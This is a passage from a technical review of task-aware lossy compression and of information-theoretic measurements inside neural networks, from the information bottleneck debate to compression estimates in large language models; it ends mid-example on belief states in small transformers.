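One way to compress for many tasks at once is to specify changes to the input that should never affect the answer. Brightening a photograph, for example, doesn't change whether it shows a dog. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) grouped inputs that are transformed versions of one another. They included every task for which all members of a group have the same probabilities for the answer. There are infinitely many such tasks, including some nobody has thought of yet.

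The hardest of these tasks is to name the group itself, which they write as M(X). Every other permitted task depends on the input only through its group, so the log loss that compression adds to it can't exceed H(M(X)|Z), the remaining uncertainty about the group. If we tolerate δ bits of added log loss on every permitted task, Z must therefore leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about M(X). The lowest rate that achieves this is

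Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ, for δ up to H(M(X)).

For 100 tosses of a fair coin, if the permitted tasks ignore the order of the tosses, M(X) is the number of heads. Storing it takes about 4.4 bits instead of 100. If no two inputs are equivalent, the formula becomes H(X) − δ, which quantifies the universal-task argument by showing that each bit of rate we save can add a full bit of log loss on some task. Researchers who study sequence prediction similarly merge histories that lead to the same predictions.

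Users can rarely write down M(X), but they can usually supply the transformations. Dubois and colleagues trained one compressor to reconstruct the original image from a transformed version, and another to recognize which codes came from the same original image, without reconstructing anything. The rate depended heavily on the transformations. On the MNIST digits, three sets that preserved the digit but removed increasing amounts of other detail gave rates of 185, 79 and 5.7 bits per image. The last set replaced each image with a random example of the same digit, leaving only the digit's identity, which takes at least 3.3 bits to encode.

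Their best-known result uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They treated swapping an image for its caption as the transformation, kept CLIP's weights fixed, and trained a small compressor on its output. This reduced the average ImageNet photograph from 1.49 million bits as a JPEG to about 1,350 bits, a factor of 1,104. A classifier trained on the compressed codes was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a strong classifier trained on the photographs.

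That comparison used ImageNet's JPEG files as stored, at a higher quality than classification needs. A fairer comparison, on the smaller image dataset STL10, takes each method at its lowest classification error. JPEG files were 3 times smaller than lossless PNG files, WebP files 13 times smaller, and codes from the second compressor 121 times smaller with no drop in accuracy. The codes were therefore still about nine times smaller than the WebP files. On images of biological tissue, however, compressing CLIP's output lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.9%.

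Dubois and colleagues also looked for lost information directly, by counting images that had the same code but different labels. They concluded that the codes could support error-free prediction on all eight datasets. This is weak evidence, because with more than a thousand bits per image, random serial numbers would almost certainly pass the same test. The accuracy of the trained classifiers is more convincing, because a classifier could not label new images from random serial numbers.

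They acknowledge that discarded information cannot be recovered if the tasks change. A code that treats a photograph and its caption as equivalent may be useless for marking which pixels belong to which object. They suggest keeping one original copy and compressing only the duplicates. The method also needs transformations that preserve the answers but remove much detail, and these may be hard to find for some tasks.

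### Adding a task to an existing feature

Engineers often compress a feature that a network has computed, instead of the original input. Furutanpey and Bunte asked when this remains safe after somebody adds a task. In their simplest example, S is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5, and the encoder sees only Y, which is S/2 rounded down.

| S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
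| Feature Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Is S ≥ 2? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is S ≥ 3? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is S ≥ 4? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The feature Y determines the answers to "S ≥ 2" and "S ≥ 4". The three possible pairs of answers are equally likely, so storing them takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Storing the answers to "S ≥ 2" and "S ≥ 3" takes only 1.459 bits, because their three possible pairs have probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Y holds 1.585 bits, which is more than enough, but it merges 2 with 3. A decoder therefore has to guess the answer to "S ≥ 3" whenever Y = 1, and it is wrong one time in six overall.

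In a version where random noise flips each label 5% of the time, an encoder that sees only Y can't get the error rate for "S ≥ 3" below 20%, however many bits it sends. An encoder that sees S can reach the minimum of 5% by adding 0.54 bits to the 0.92 bits it needs for "S ≥ 2".

Even a feature that supports every best prediction can be inefficient for compression. Let W and K be independent fair bits, where K determines how reliable the label is. The label disagrees with W 5% of the time in one state of K and 45% of the time in the other. W is the best prediction in both states, with an average error rate of 25%. If a 30% error rate is tolerated, an encoder that sees only W needs 0.53 bits per sample, while one that also sees K needs 0.34, and the decoder does not need K. The second encoder needs fewer bits because it can concentrate its errors in conveying W in the state where the label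 is nearly a coin toss, where they add little to the error rate.

If we add a task with the two reliabilities swapped and the same tolerance, mistakes that matter little on one task matter a lot on the other, and both encoders need 0.53 bits.

Furutanpey and Bunte proved a general condition for when letting the encoder see only the feature raises the minimum rate, and they built working codes for a case with three classes. For the original task alone, an encoder that saw only the class needed no more bits than one that saw everything. They then added a noisy task with the same best prediction. At the chosen tolerances, any encoder that saw only the class needed at least 0.819 bits per symbol. Their codes, which also used the label's reliability, met both tolerances at 0.813 bits.

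### Experiments with image codecs

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* explains that a typical lossy codec transforms an image into coefficients, rounds them, and stores the rounded values losslessly, using shorter codewords for common values. The decoder then reverses the transformation. JPEG uses fixed linear formulas for the transformations, while neural codecs use trained networks.

Furutanpey and Bunte began with the two bird species whose wing patch faded from the reconstructed picture, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. They took activations from the last block of ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and trained another network to turn them back into pictures. Classifiers trained to tell the species apart were right 93.3% of the time from the activations and 82.5% from the reconstructed pictures. The gap is six or seven of the 60 test photographs, so its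 exact size is uncertain. Still, someone who inspected only the pictures could easily have concluded that the network had lost a distinction that the activations mostly preserved.

Their ImageNet experiment tested whether training a codec for broad categories also preserves narrow ones. Two codecs compressed early activations of ResNet-50 for photographs in 30 broad categories and 240 narrow ones. One codec's training objective included only the broad categories, and the other's included both. The limits on accuracy loss from compression were three percentage points for broad categories and five for narrow ones. The codec trained on both met these limits at 0.267 bits per pixel. The codec trained only on broad categories used 0.198 bits per pixel and exceeded both limits on the test images.

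The difference of 0.07 bits per pixel is an unreliable estimate of the extra bits needed to preserve the narrow categories. The lower-rate codec met both limits on the images that Furutanpey and Bunte used to select it, but on the test images it failed even the task in its training objective. This result does show that a codec that passes by a small margin on one sample can fail on another.

They obtained a different result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 20 broad classes and 100 narrow ones. They trained a network on the broad classes, then trained a codec to preserve the 20 scores from which the network makes its prediction. They used no narrow labels to train either one. A narrow-class classifier trained on uncompressed activations was only 40.9% accurate on decoded ones. When they left the compressed messages unchanged and retrained the classifier on decoded activations,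 its accuracy rose to 60.3%, close to the roughly 63% achievable with uncompressed activations.

Message size helps explain this. A similar codec used about 2 bits per pixel, or roughly 2,000 bits for a 32-by-32 image, while the broad and narrow labels together fit in 11 bits. Furutanpey and Bunte prove that the information a message holds beyond its intended target is at most its actual rate minus the minimum rate for that target. With so many spare bits, the codec did not have to drop the narrow classes.

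In another experiment, Furutanpey and Bunte compressed photographs of rooms and tried to recover depth, object categories and edges. One codec was trained only to preserve the photographs. Task decoders trained on its compressed codes missed a moderate requirement for depth. But when the same codes were decoded into pictures and given to an existing depth predictor, the results met the strictest depth requirement. Pictures were the better input here because the existing predictor could use them, whereas turning activations into pictures had made the birds harder to identify in the earlier experiment.

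Whether a codec passed also depended on the error measure. A codec trained only on depth met a loose limit on log loss for object categories, but the regions it predicted for objects had an average overlap with the reference labels of less than 1% of the combined area of the two. The uncompressed photographs gave about 14%. Someone who needed a map of the objects and checked only the log loss would have accepted a useless code.

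### Information that a decoder cannot use

Mutual information can't explain the CIFAR result, because the message held the same information before and after retraining. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the decoder. We first choose a family V of permitted prediction models. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any model in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

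I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible model, this equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in a cipher that unlimited computation could break. The messages hold as much information about the enemy's plans before decryption as after, but a reader who can't break the cipher can use almost none of it.

Consider the two bits stored earlier, A = X1 XOR X2 and B = X2, and suppose V contains only logistic regressions, models that turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. A and B together determine X1, so they hold 1 bit of information about it. But neither is related to X1 on its own, so the best logistic regression gives both a weight of zero and predicts 50% every time. The usable information about X1 is therefore 0. If we compress the pair to the single bit A XOR B, which equals X1, the usable information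 rises to 1 bit although the rate is halved.

The data processing inequality does not apply to usable information, so computation can create it. If we measure the loss from compression as I_V(X→Y) − I_V(Z→Y), it can be negative when the permitted decoders predict Y better from the compressed Z than from X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much information a decoder can use from a representation beyond what another variable already provides.

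Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the models' log-probabilities are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The error is larger for richer families of models. Training a probe and measuring its log loss therefore gives a reasonable estimate for that kind of probe, but it is weak evidence of what a different decoder could extract.

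de Andrade and Bajić (2024), in *Towards Task-Compatible Compressible Representations*, used this framework to explain why a code trained for one task often helps less with another than its information content suggests. They added a small reward for reconstructing the original image with a simple decoder. With codes trained to estimate depth in street scenes, this reduced the bits needed for a given reconstruction quality by 85% in one setup and 22% in another. Depth estimation improved as well. They argue that the reward prevents the code from becoming too specialized for its own decoder. However, rewarding reconstruction also changes which information the encoder keeps, so the experiment doesn't separate greater usability from more relevant content.

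### Sufficient messages and receivers that cannot read them

Sometimes the receiver is a classifier that nobody can retrain. *The Hidden Perception Constraint in Task-Aware Compression* (Liyanaarachchi, Akkoc et al., 2026) considers a disease detector trained mostly on patients of one race and then used on a patient of another. Its decision boundaries may be wrong for the new patient, so the detector can miss the target error rate even when it receives a perfect copy of the data. To reach the lowest possible error, the encoder must make the best diagnosis itself and send at least enough bits to convey it. The decoder then produces data that falls on the correct side of the detector's boundaries.

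If the boundaries are unknown, they propose making the reconstruction resemble data that the classifier is known to handle well, and they prove a bound on the resulting error. But this also moves the reconstruction away from the original, and a user may have limits on that too.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, study a similar problem in teams of language models. A sender that sees a lot of context writes a short message to a receiver, which must choose the next action. They call a message sufficient if, given the message and the receiver's own view, the full context provides no further information about the right action. They also limit the message's entropy to a chosen fraction of the context's entropy. They prove that, however small that fraction, there are tasks and limited receivers for which the receiver makes no errors with the full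 context but has an error rate arbitrarily close to one half with a sufficient message.

A message can determine the answer even though a limited decoder may fail to recover it, as an example with parity shows. Suppose the context contains the answer as a plain bit, along with a lot of irrelevant material. The message consists of k random-looking bits whose XOR is the answer, so it is much shorter than the context and still determines the answer. A receiver that can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold can read the plain bit from the context. When it uses the message instead, its error rate is 25% for k = 2 and approaches 50% as k grows.

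The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also assumes a receiver that can't rewrite the message into a more convenient form, which a language model with time to reason sometimes could. Xie and colleagues tested messages sent from a larger Qwen language model to a smaller one. They counted an answer as correct only if the receiver picked both the right target, such as a file, and the right kind of action.

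| Receiver's information | ContextBench (code) | ToolSandbox (tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own view only | 63.3% | 88.9% |
| The full context | 29.4% | 90.3% |
| A short message | 77.5% | 65.3% |

On ContextBench, the full context reduced accuracy by more than half and the short message improved it, so compression created usable information for this receiver. On ToolSandbox, the short message lowered accuracy. Accuracy there rose to 91.7% when a copy of the receiver's model wrote the messages instead of the larger model, which suggests that the problem was how the larger model wrote them. The ToolSandbox results come from only 72 decisions, and they don't test the theorem itself because nobody established that the messages were sufficient.

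Xie and colleagues divide the loss into content that never enters the message, content the receiver fails to extract from it, and content the receiver recovers but does not act on correctly. To study the receiver's part, they gave different receivers the same fixed message. Some chose the wrong action even after identifying the right target. A better message may not fix such errors, because the receiver already had the content it needed.

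### Preserving the answers to many questions

When a system has to answer many kinds of questions, average accuracy can hide a serious loss of accuracy on one of them. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (Ivry, 2026) studies models that answer questions about recordings. Under its criterion, the best achievable error from the compressed audio may exceed the best from the original by no more than a set tolerance for every permitted question. This criterion restricts Blackwell's comparison to a stated list of questions and a stated loss.

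The experiments test families of questions, such as those about speech or music. Splitting a family into smaller ones can raise the worst average increase but never lower it, so a setting that passes with broad families may fail with narrow ones. In one set of 125 comparisons, switching between two definitions of the families changed the verdict in 29.

Ivry compared two ways of compressing the audio. One keeps a fraction of the one-second chunks and discards the rest. The other uses EnCodec, a neural codec that keeps the full length but stores the sound less precisely. For the model Qwen2-Audio, tested on 5,580 recordings, compression increased the error rate by these percentage points:

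| Compression | All questions | Speech | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 80% of the chunks | 5.23 | 8.59 | 4.18 |
| Keep 95% of the chunks | 2.46 | 4.67 | 1.51 |
| EnCodec, 3 kilobits per second | 2.63 | 0.45 | 4.98 |

The last two settings look almost equally good on average, but dropping chunks mostly hurt speech questions, and EnCodec mostly hurt questions about sounds. A plausible reason is that dropping a second of audio can remove a crucial word, while speech stays intelligible when the sound is less precise.

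The contrast was sharper on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding. EnCodec at 1.5 kilobits per second raised Qwen2-Audio's overall error rate by 3 percentage points but its emotion-recognition error rate by 25. Ivry's final test used 3,812 groups of recordings across MMSU's 47 question types, an average of about 80 questions per type, so the figures for individual types are imprecise. None of the compressed settings he selected was confirmed to stay within five points for every family.

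Large gaps between families don't always come from compression. On BigBench Audio, the gap between the worst family and the average was almost 40 points, yet the model's answers hardly changed with the amount of audio retained. Ivry attributes the gap to existing differences between the families that canceled out in the average.

An encoder that receives the question in advance can use a lower rate. Suppose a recording contains two independent facts of 1 bit each, and a user is equally likely to ask about either. The encoder must keep both bits unless it receives the question first, in which case it needs only 1. The resulting file can't be used to answer the other question, so this method suits a live conversation better than an archive.

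### What a failed readout shows

Ivry's measurements use a fixed model, so they don't directly reveal what the audio lost. He separates the effects with an identity:

increase in the model's error = increase in the best possible error + the model's shortfall on compressed audio − its shortfall on the original.

The shortfall is the gap between the model's error and the lowest error anyone could achieve from the same audio. Suppose the lowest possible error is 10% with or without compression, but the model's error rises from 20% to 30%. Compression has removed nothing needed to answer the question, so the whole increase comes from the model. Now suppose the lowest possible error rises from 10% to 15% while the model's error stays at 20%. Compression has removed useful information, but the test doesn't detect the loss because this model wasn't using that information.

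A failed readout therefore shows only that one decoder, as trained, didn't produce the answer. If the task scope allows only that decoder, this is enough to reject the compression, and the cause matters only for fixing it. If the scope allows new decoders, the CIFAR result is a reason to retrain on the compressed version before concluding that information is missing. Ivry tested four audio models on the same 200 compressed recordings and found that error increased for all of them under every setting. This makes lost information more likely but, as he points out, doesn't prove it, since all four could have trouble with the same unfamiliar input.

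Proving that information was lost requires evidence about the encoding itself. The evidence can be two inputs that need different answers but always produce the same message, as 2 and 3 do in the six-state example, or a message that is too short. Naming one of 100 equally common classes without error takes 6.6 bits, so a 5-bit message must lose some of that information whatever the decoder. The CIFAR messages were hundreds of times longer than this minimum, so low scores from any number of classifiers could not have shown that the information about the narrow classes was lost.

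## Measurements of information inside trained networks

A trained network is a chain of encoders, so later layers can lose information about the input but never regain it. If we could measure I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) for each layer Z during training, we would know how much a network discards and when. Researchers have tried to measure these quantities since 2017, but they disagree about whether their estimates measure lost information.

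### The claim that training fits first and compresses later

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed plotting each layer as a point on the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical axis. No layer can rise above the information bottleneck's curve of best solutions. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that networks should move toward this curve, because complex representations are hard to learn reliably from a limited number of examples. In the bound they used, the possible gap between a representation's apparent and true information about the label grows with the number of codewords, roughly 2 to the power of I(X;Z). They concluded that compression is necessary for generalization, meaning good performance on new examples. The paper was purely theoretical. It sketched a possible path from layer to layer in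 a finished network, but it did not divide training into phases.

Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby published measurements in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their network had 12 binary inputs, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an entropy of 12 bits. The input almost entirely determined the yes-or-no label. The hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose output flattens near −1 and 1.

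"Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" estimates the information in a layer by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recording the bin for each neuron's output. Two inputs count as different only if at least one neuron puts them in different bins. Because the network is deterministic, the estimate of I(X;Z) is the entropy of the combinations of bins. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different combinations, and 2 bits if they produce four equally common ones.

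Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, and the information in the layers changed in similar ways across networks. During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Once the errors are small, the variation in adjustments between batches is larger than the average adjustment, so the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this removes information about the input that the label doesn't require, and that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit (do much worse on new examples than on the training examples).

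Their own results included an exception: in networks trained on only 5% of the input patterns, the compression phase also removed a significant amount of information about the label. They measured information only on small synthetic problems. On the MNIST digits, they checked only that the weight adjustments also changed from consistent to random.

### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used activation function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, with an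 estimator that does not use bins.

A single neuron is enough to explain the difference. Suppose it multiplies an input drawn from a standard normal distribution by a weight w, then applies tanh. With 30 bins, the estimated information is about 1.7 bits when w = 0.05, because the outputs occupy only a few bins near zero. It rises to about 4.9 bits when w = 1, because the outputs spread over all the bins. When w = 100, nearly every output lands in the first or last bin, and the estimate falls to just over 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the neuron discards nothing at any of these weights.

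With ReLU, half the inputs land in the bin for zero, and the estimated information about the other half keeps growing with the weight. The estimate also depends on the position of the bins. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, most layers of the original tanh network no longer showed compression.

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) also tested whether compression explains generalization. It studied networks without activation functions, for which the information can be calculated exactly after assuming some noise in the activations. None of these networks compressed, but one generalized well and another overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the input patterns did compress but still overfitted modestly.

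Randomness from sampling batches did not explain compression either. Tanh networks still compressed when every weight update used the whole training set, which removes that randomness. In ReLU networks, the weight updates changed from consistent to random without any compression.

The estimated information can change even when generalization does not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2. Halving w1 and doubling w2 leaves every prediction the same, so the network generalizes just as well. But the hidden activations are now half as large relative to the assumed noise, so the estimated information falls.

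### What the bins measure

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the true I(X;Z) could not have changed during the original experiment. For almost any choice of weights, a deterministic tanh network gives different inputs different activations. Even a two-neuron layer can keep every input distinct through very small differences in its outputs. I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits throughout training when there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite when the inputs are continuous.

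Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller bins, and the estimates approached the constant 12 bits. Saxe and colleagues found the same when they used the full precision of the computer's numbers. The estimates fell only in the smallest layers near the end of training, when tanh outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

The bins had detected a change in the arrangement of the activations. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates this with 512 inputs from four equally common classes. Suppose a layer gathers each class into its own cluster. The estimate then depends on the size of the bins:

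| Bin size | Estimated I(X;Z) |
|---|---|
| Smaller than the gaps between inputs in the same cluster | About 9 bits |
| Larger than those gaps but smaller than the gaps between clusters | About 2 bits |
| Larger than the gaps between clusters | About 0 bits |

To test the clustering explanation, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add random noise to every hidden neuron on each run. In these networks, I(X;Z) is finite and can change, because noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart. An MNIST network averaged about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 with ten times as much noise.

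I(X;Z) fell during training in some of the noisy networks. Whether or not it fell, it changed with how tightly the inputs clustered. Clusters also formed in ordinary networks without noise, where the binned estimate changed with the clustering too.

Clustering still matters for compression. A binned estimate measures how well someone could tell the inputs apart from activations rounded to the nearest bin, so it resembles the usable information discussed earlier. But the next layer receives the exact values and can amplify a tiny difference with a large weight. A binned estimate can therefore be higher for a later layer than for an earlier one, which the data processing inequality rules out for the true mutual information.

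### Replies from defenders of the compression phase

One reply was that fixed, equal bins suit tanh but not ReLU, whose outputs have no upper limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the bins to the distribution of activations in each layer. With this method, ReLU networks showed compression, which fixed bins had consistently underestimated. However, Geiger notes that the timing of compression during training depended on the starting weights.

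Other estimators gave conflicting results. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both phases in a deeper ReLU network on MNIST. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used a network with noisy layers and reduced the inputs and activations to four numbers each before estimating the information between them. It found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of smaller phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

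These replies support the view that ReLU activations can cluster during training. They don't answer Goldfeld's objection, because the quantity being estimated is constant and a better choice of bins cannot make it fall. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. Shwartz-Ziv himself later wrote one of the five with Alemi, and in it they also argued against a causal link between compression and generalization.

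Geiger judged the evidence against such a link more convincing than the evidence for it. He also found that the convolutional layers of image networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, seem to keep enough information throughout training to tell all the pictures in a dataset apart.

### A method for large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, reported that large language models also expand their representations and then compress them. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn to predict the next token. Recording a bin for every neuron would take far too much memory in such large models. Conklin and colleagues instead used a "soft entropy" estimator from Conklin's earlier work. For each layer, it follows these steps:

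1. Scale the activation vector at each token position to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions.
3. Divide each activation vector into shares that add up to 1, giving larger shares to the reference directions it most resembles.
4. Average the shares over all positions and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same separately for each label, such as all positions where the current token is "the", and average these entropies according to how common each label is.
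6. Subtract the answer in step 5 from the answer in step 4.

The difference is large when activations point in similar directions at positions with the same label and in different directions at positions with different labels. Conklin and colleagues divide this difference by the maximum possible entropy, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and average the result over layers.

The estimate equals the information the label gives about one reference direction drawn at random according to the shares. It can't exceed 6.64 bits, although identifying one of 1,000 equally common tokens takes about 10 bits. The highest value for the current token in any finished model was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit. A model's exact activations may contain much more. Conklin and colleagues use the estimates to compare models on the same text and don't claim to measure the true entropy of the activations.

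The choice of labels also limits the measurement. A model's full input at any position is all the text so far, up to 512 tokens in these experiments. Most passages of that length occur only once, so a separate entropy cannot be estimated for each. Conklin and colleagues therefore use shorter contexts as labels. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram level, X is the last two tokens and Y is the next two. The longest labels use four tokens on each side.

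### Two phases in OLMo2

OLMo2 is a family of open language models whose developers released saved versions from throughout training. Conklin and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 samples of web text from the C4 dataset. Early in training, the estimated information about both the current token and the next one increased. When the model's prediction loss began to level off, the information about the current token started to fall, while the information about the next token stayed about the same. This second phase took up most of training. The pattern also appeared with two other datasets and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

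With labels of three or four tokens, the estimated information about the following text, I(Y;Z), also fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the preceding and following text are so alike in a language model that compressing one also compresses the other. The model's prediction loss did not rise during this phase, so the lower estimate did not mean that the model had become worse at predicting the next token.

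The 32-billion-parameter model followed much the same path as the 7-billion one. The 1-billion model completed the first phase, but its estimates then oscillated without approaching what Conklin and colleagues regard as optimal compression. They suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data.

Results from a second family, Pythia, make a simple size threshold unlikely. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues conclude that the larger Pythia model probably needed more training, so the amount of data seems to matter as well as model size.

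### Testing the claim of optimal compression

Conklin and colleagues measure how well a model compresses by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z). They treat 1 as optimal because, under the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). A ratio of 1 is a straight line on the information plane, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this line is generally a looser bound than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not calculate for the largest vocabularies.

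The loose limit alone would not undermine the claim, since a model close to the line would be even closer to a curve below it. But the ratio doesn't measure the distance to that curve. The line and the curve coincide when the input determines the output, and text rarely determines its next word. Making a representation coarser can also raise its ratio. In the earlier example with four inputs, the smallest representation that keeps everything about Y is optimal, but only 0.28 of its 2 bits are about Y, a ratio of 0.14. Merging the inputs by predicted class raises the ratio to 0.19, although it loses about a third of the information about Y.

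A more serious problem with token-level labels is that the ratio can exceed 1. The data processing inequality prevents this when X is the full input, but not when X is only the current token, because the activations also depend on earlier tokens. Suppose the current and previous tokens are independent fair bits, the next token will repeat the previous one, and a layer stores only the previous token. The layer then has 1 bit of information about the next token and none about the current one, so the ratio is infinite.

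Longer labels include more of the input, but many of them occur only once in the sample. If every label on both sides occurred only once, step 5 would average the same entropies for X and for Y, and the ratio would be 1 for any network, even an untrained one. This could partly explain why the models look closer to optimal when the labels are longer, but not the change during training, because Conklin and colleagues measured every saved version on the same text. Their results are good evidence that the activations become organized differently as training continues, but they don't establish that the models' representations are close to the smallest possible.

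### Correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They calculated the rank correlation between each measurement and the models' combined scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, math, reasoning and instruction following.

| Measurement | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
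| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The ratio predicted scores better than either of its parts. It predicted performance on the math, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks but had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores for following instructions.

The preference result comes from a separate measurement with different labels. Conklin and colleagues used the Tulu dataset, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and measured how much information the activations contain about whether a response was preferred or rejected. They note that the preferred responses are often also more relevant or more correct. A high score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones, which would also help it on benchmarks.

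Further training to follow instructions and match human preferences consistently raised preference information in the Llama models, but among the Gemma models it did so only in the most recent generation. This training hardly changed the total information about the input, so a model can gain a particular distinction without much change in the total.

These correlations across existing models don't show that making a model's representation more compact would improve the model. Models in the same family often share data and training methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training, but they leave the experiment to future work.

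### Finding out which distinctions were lost

Even a perfect measurement of I(X;Z) would not show which information a network had discarded. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original problem, the 4,096 input patterns form 64 groups, and knowing the group is enough to predict the label as well as possible. A layer that kept only the group would need at most 6 bits, but a layer that kept only six of the twelve binary inputs would also have 6 bits. Measuring I(Y;Z) as well could show which layer is better for predicting that label, but not which other distinctions either layer had kept. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted the related limitation that randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged.

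Saxe and colleagues got a more specific answer by training a linear network on a task with 100 inputs, designed so that only 30 affected the target. The total information about the input showed no compression phase. But when they measured the two groups separately, information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The network was learning to ignore the irrelevant inputs while it learned the task, which the total measurement didn't show.

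In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the language-model paper, Conklin argues that we should ask whether compression "preserve[d] the right structure". One of his examples is an MP3 recording of a dog whistle. The format removes frequencies that people can't hear, so it would probably discard the only information in the recording. Someone would notice the loss only if they knew that the whistle mattered and checked whether it was still there.

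## Experiments where the true structure is known

In a synthetic world, the experimenter writes the rules that generate the data, so she knows which differences between inputs matter for prediction and can test whether a trained network represents each one. Nobody knows all of these differences for photographs or web text. However, synthetic worlds are small, such as a street map, a board game, or a machine with three hidden states.

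### Histories that predict the same next symbol

Suppose a machine produces three symbols, each 0 or 1. The first two are independent fair coin tosses, and the third repeats the first. After one symbol, the histories 0 and 1 give the same probabilities for the second symbol but different values for the third.

An encoder that merges the two histories doesn't change the best log loss on the next symbol, which is 1 bit either way. On the symbol after that, merging raises the best log loss from 0 to 1 bit. Merging is therefore an admissible loss only if the task scope ends at the second symbol.

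Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (Wang and Dai, 2026) puts any number k of coin tosses between the first symbol and its repetition. A summary can then merge the two histories and still support the best possible predictions of the next k symbols. After one more symbol arrives, the next k symbols include the repetition, and the old summary isn't enough to work out the new prediction.

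In computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, the target is instead the whole future. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi put two pasts in the same causal state when both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that keeps all their information about the future, so they are a minimal sufficient representation with the future as Y. In the three-symbol machine, the four possible histories after two symbols fall into two causal states, because only the first symbol still matters for prediction.

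Wang and Dai show that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. A predictor that stores the causal state exactly can therefore permanently discard the past.

They also consider what input an encoder needs. If distortion counts only lost predictive performance, an encoder given only the probabilities of the target needs no more bits than one given the whole input. The encoder in Furutanpey and Bunte's example needed more bits because it was given only the best prediction, not the probabilities.

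### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a network trained only to predict the next token keeps distinctions that matter later. Their data came from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer knows the machine's rules but sees only the tokens, so it has to infer the hidden state. Its belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states after a particular sequence of tokens.

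One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose someone starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle.

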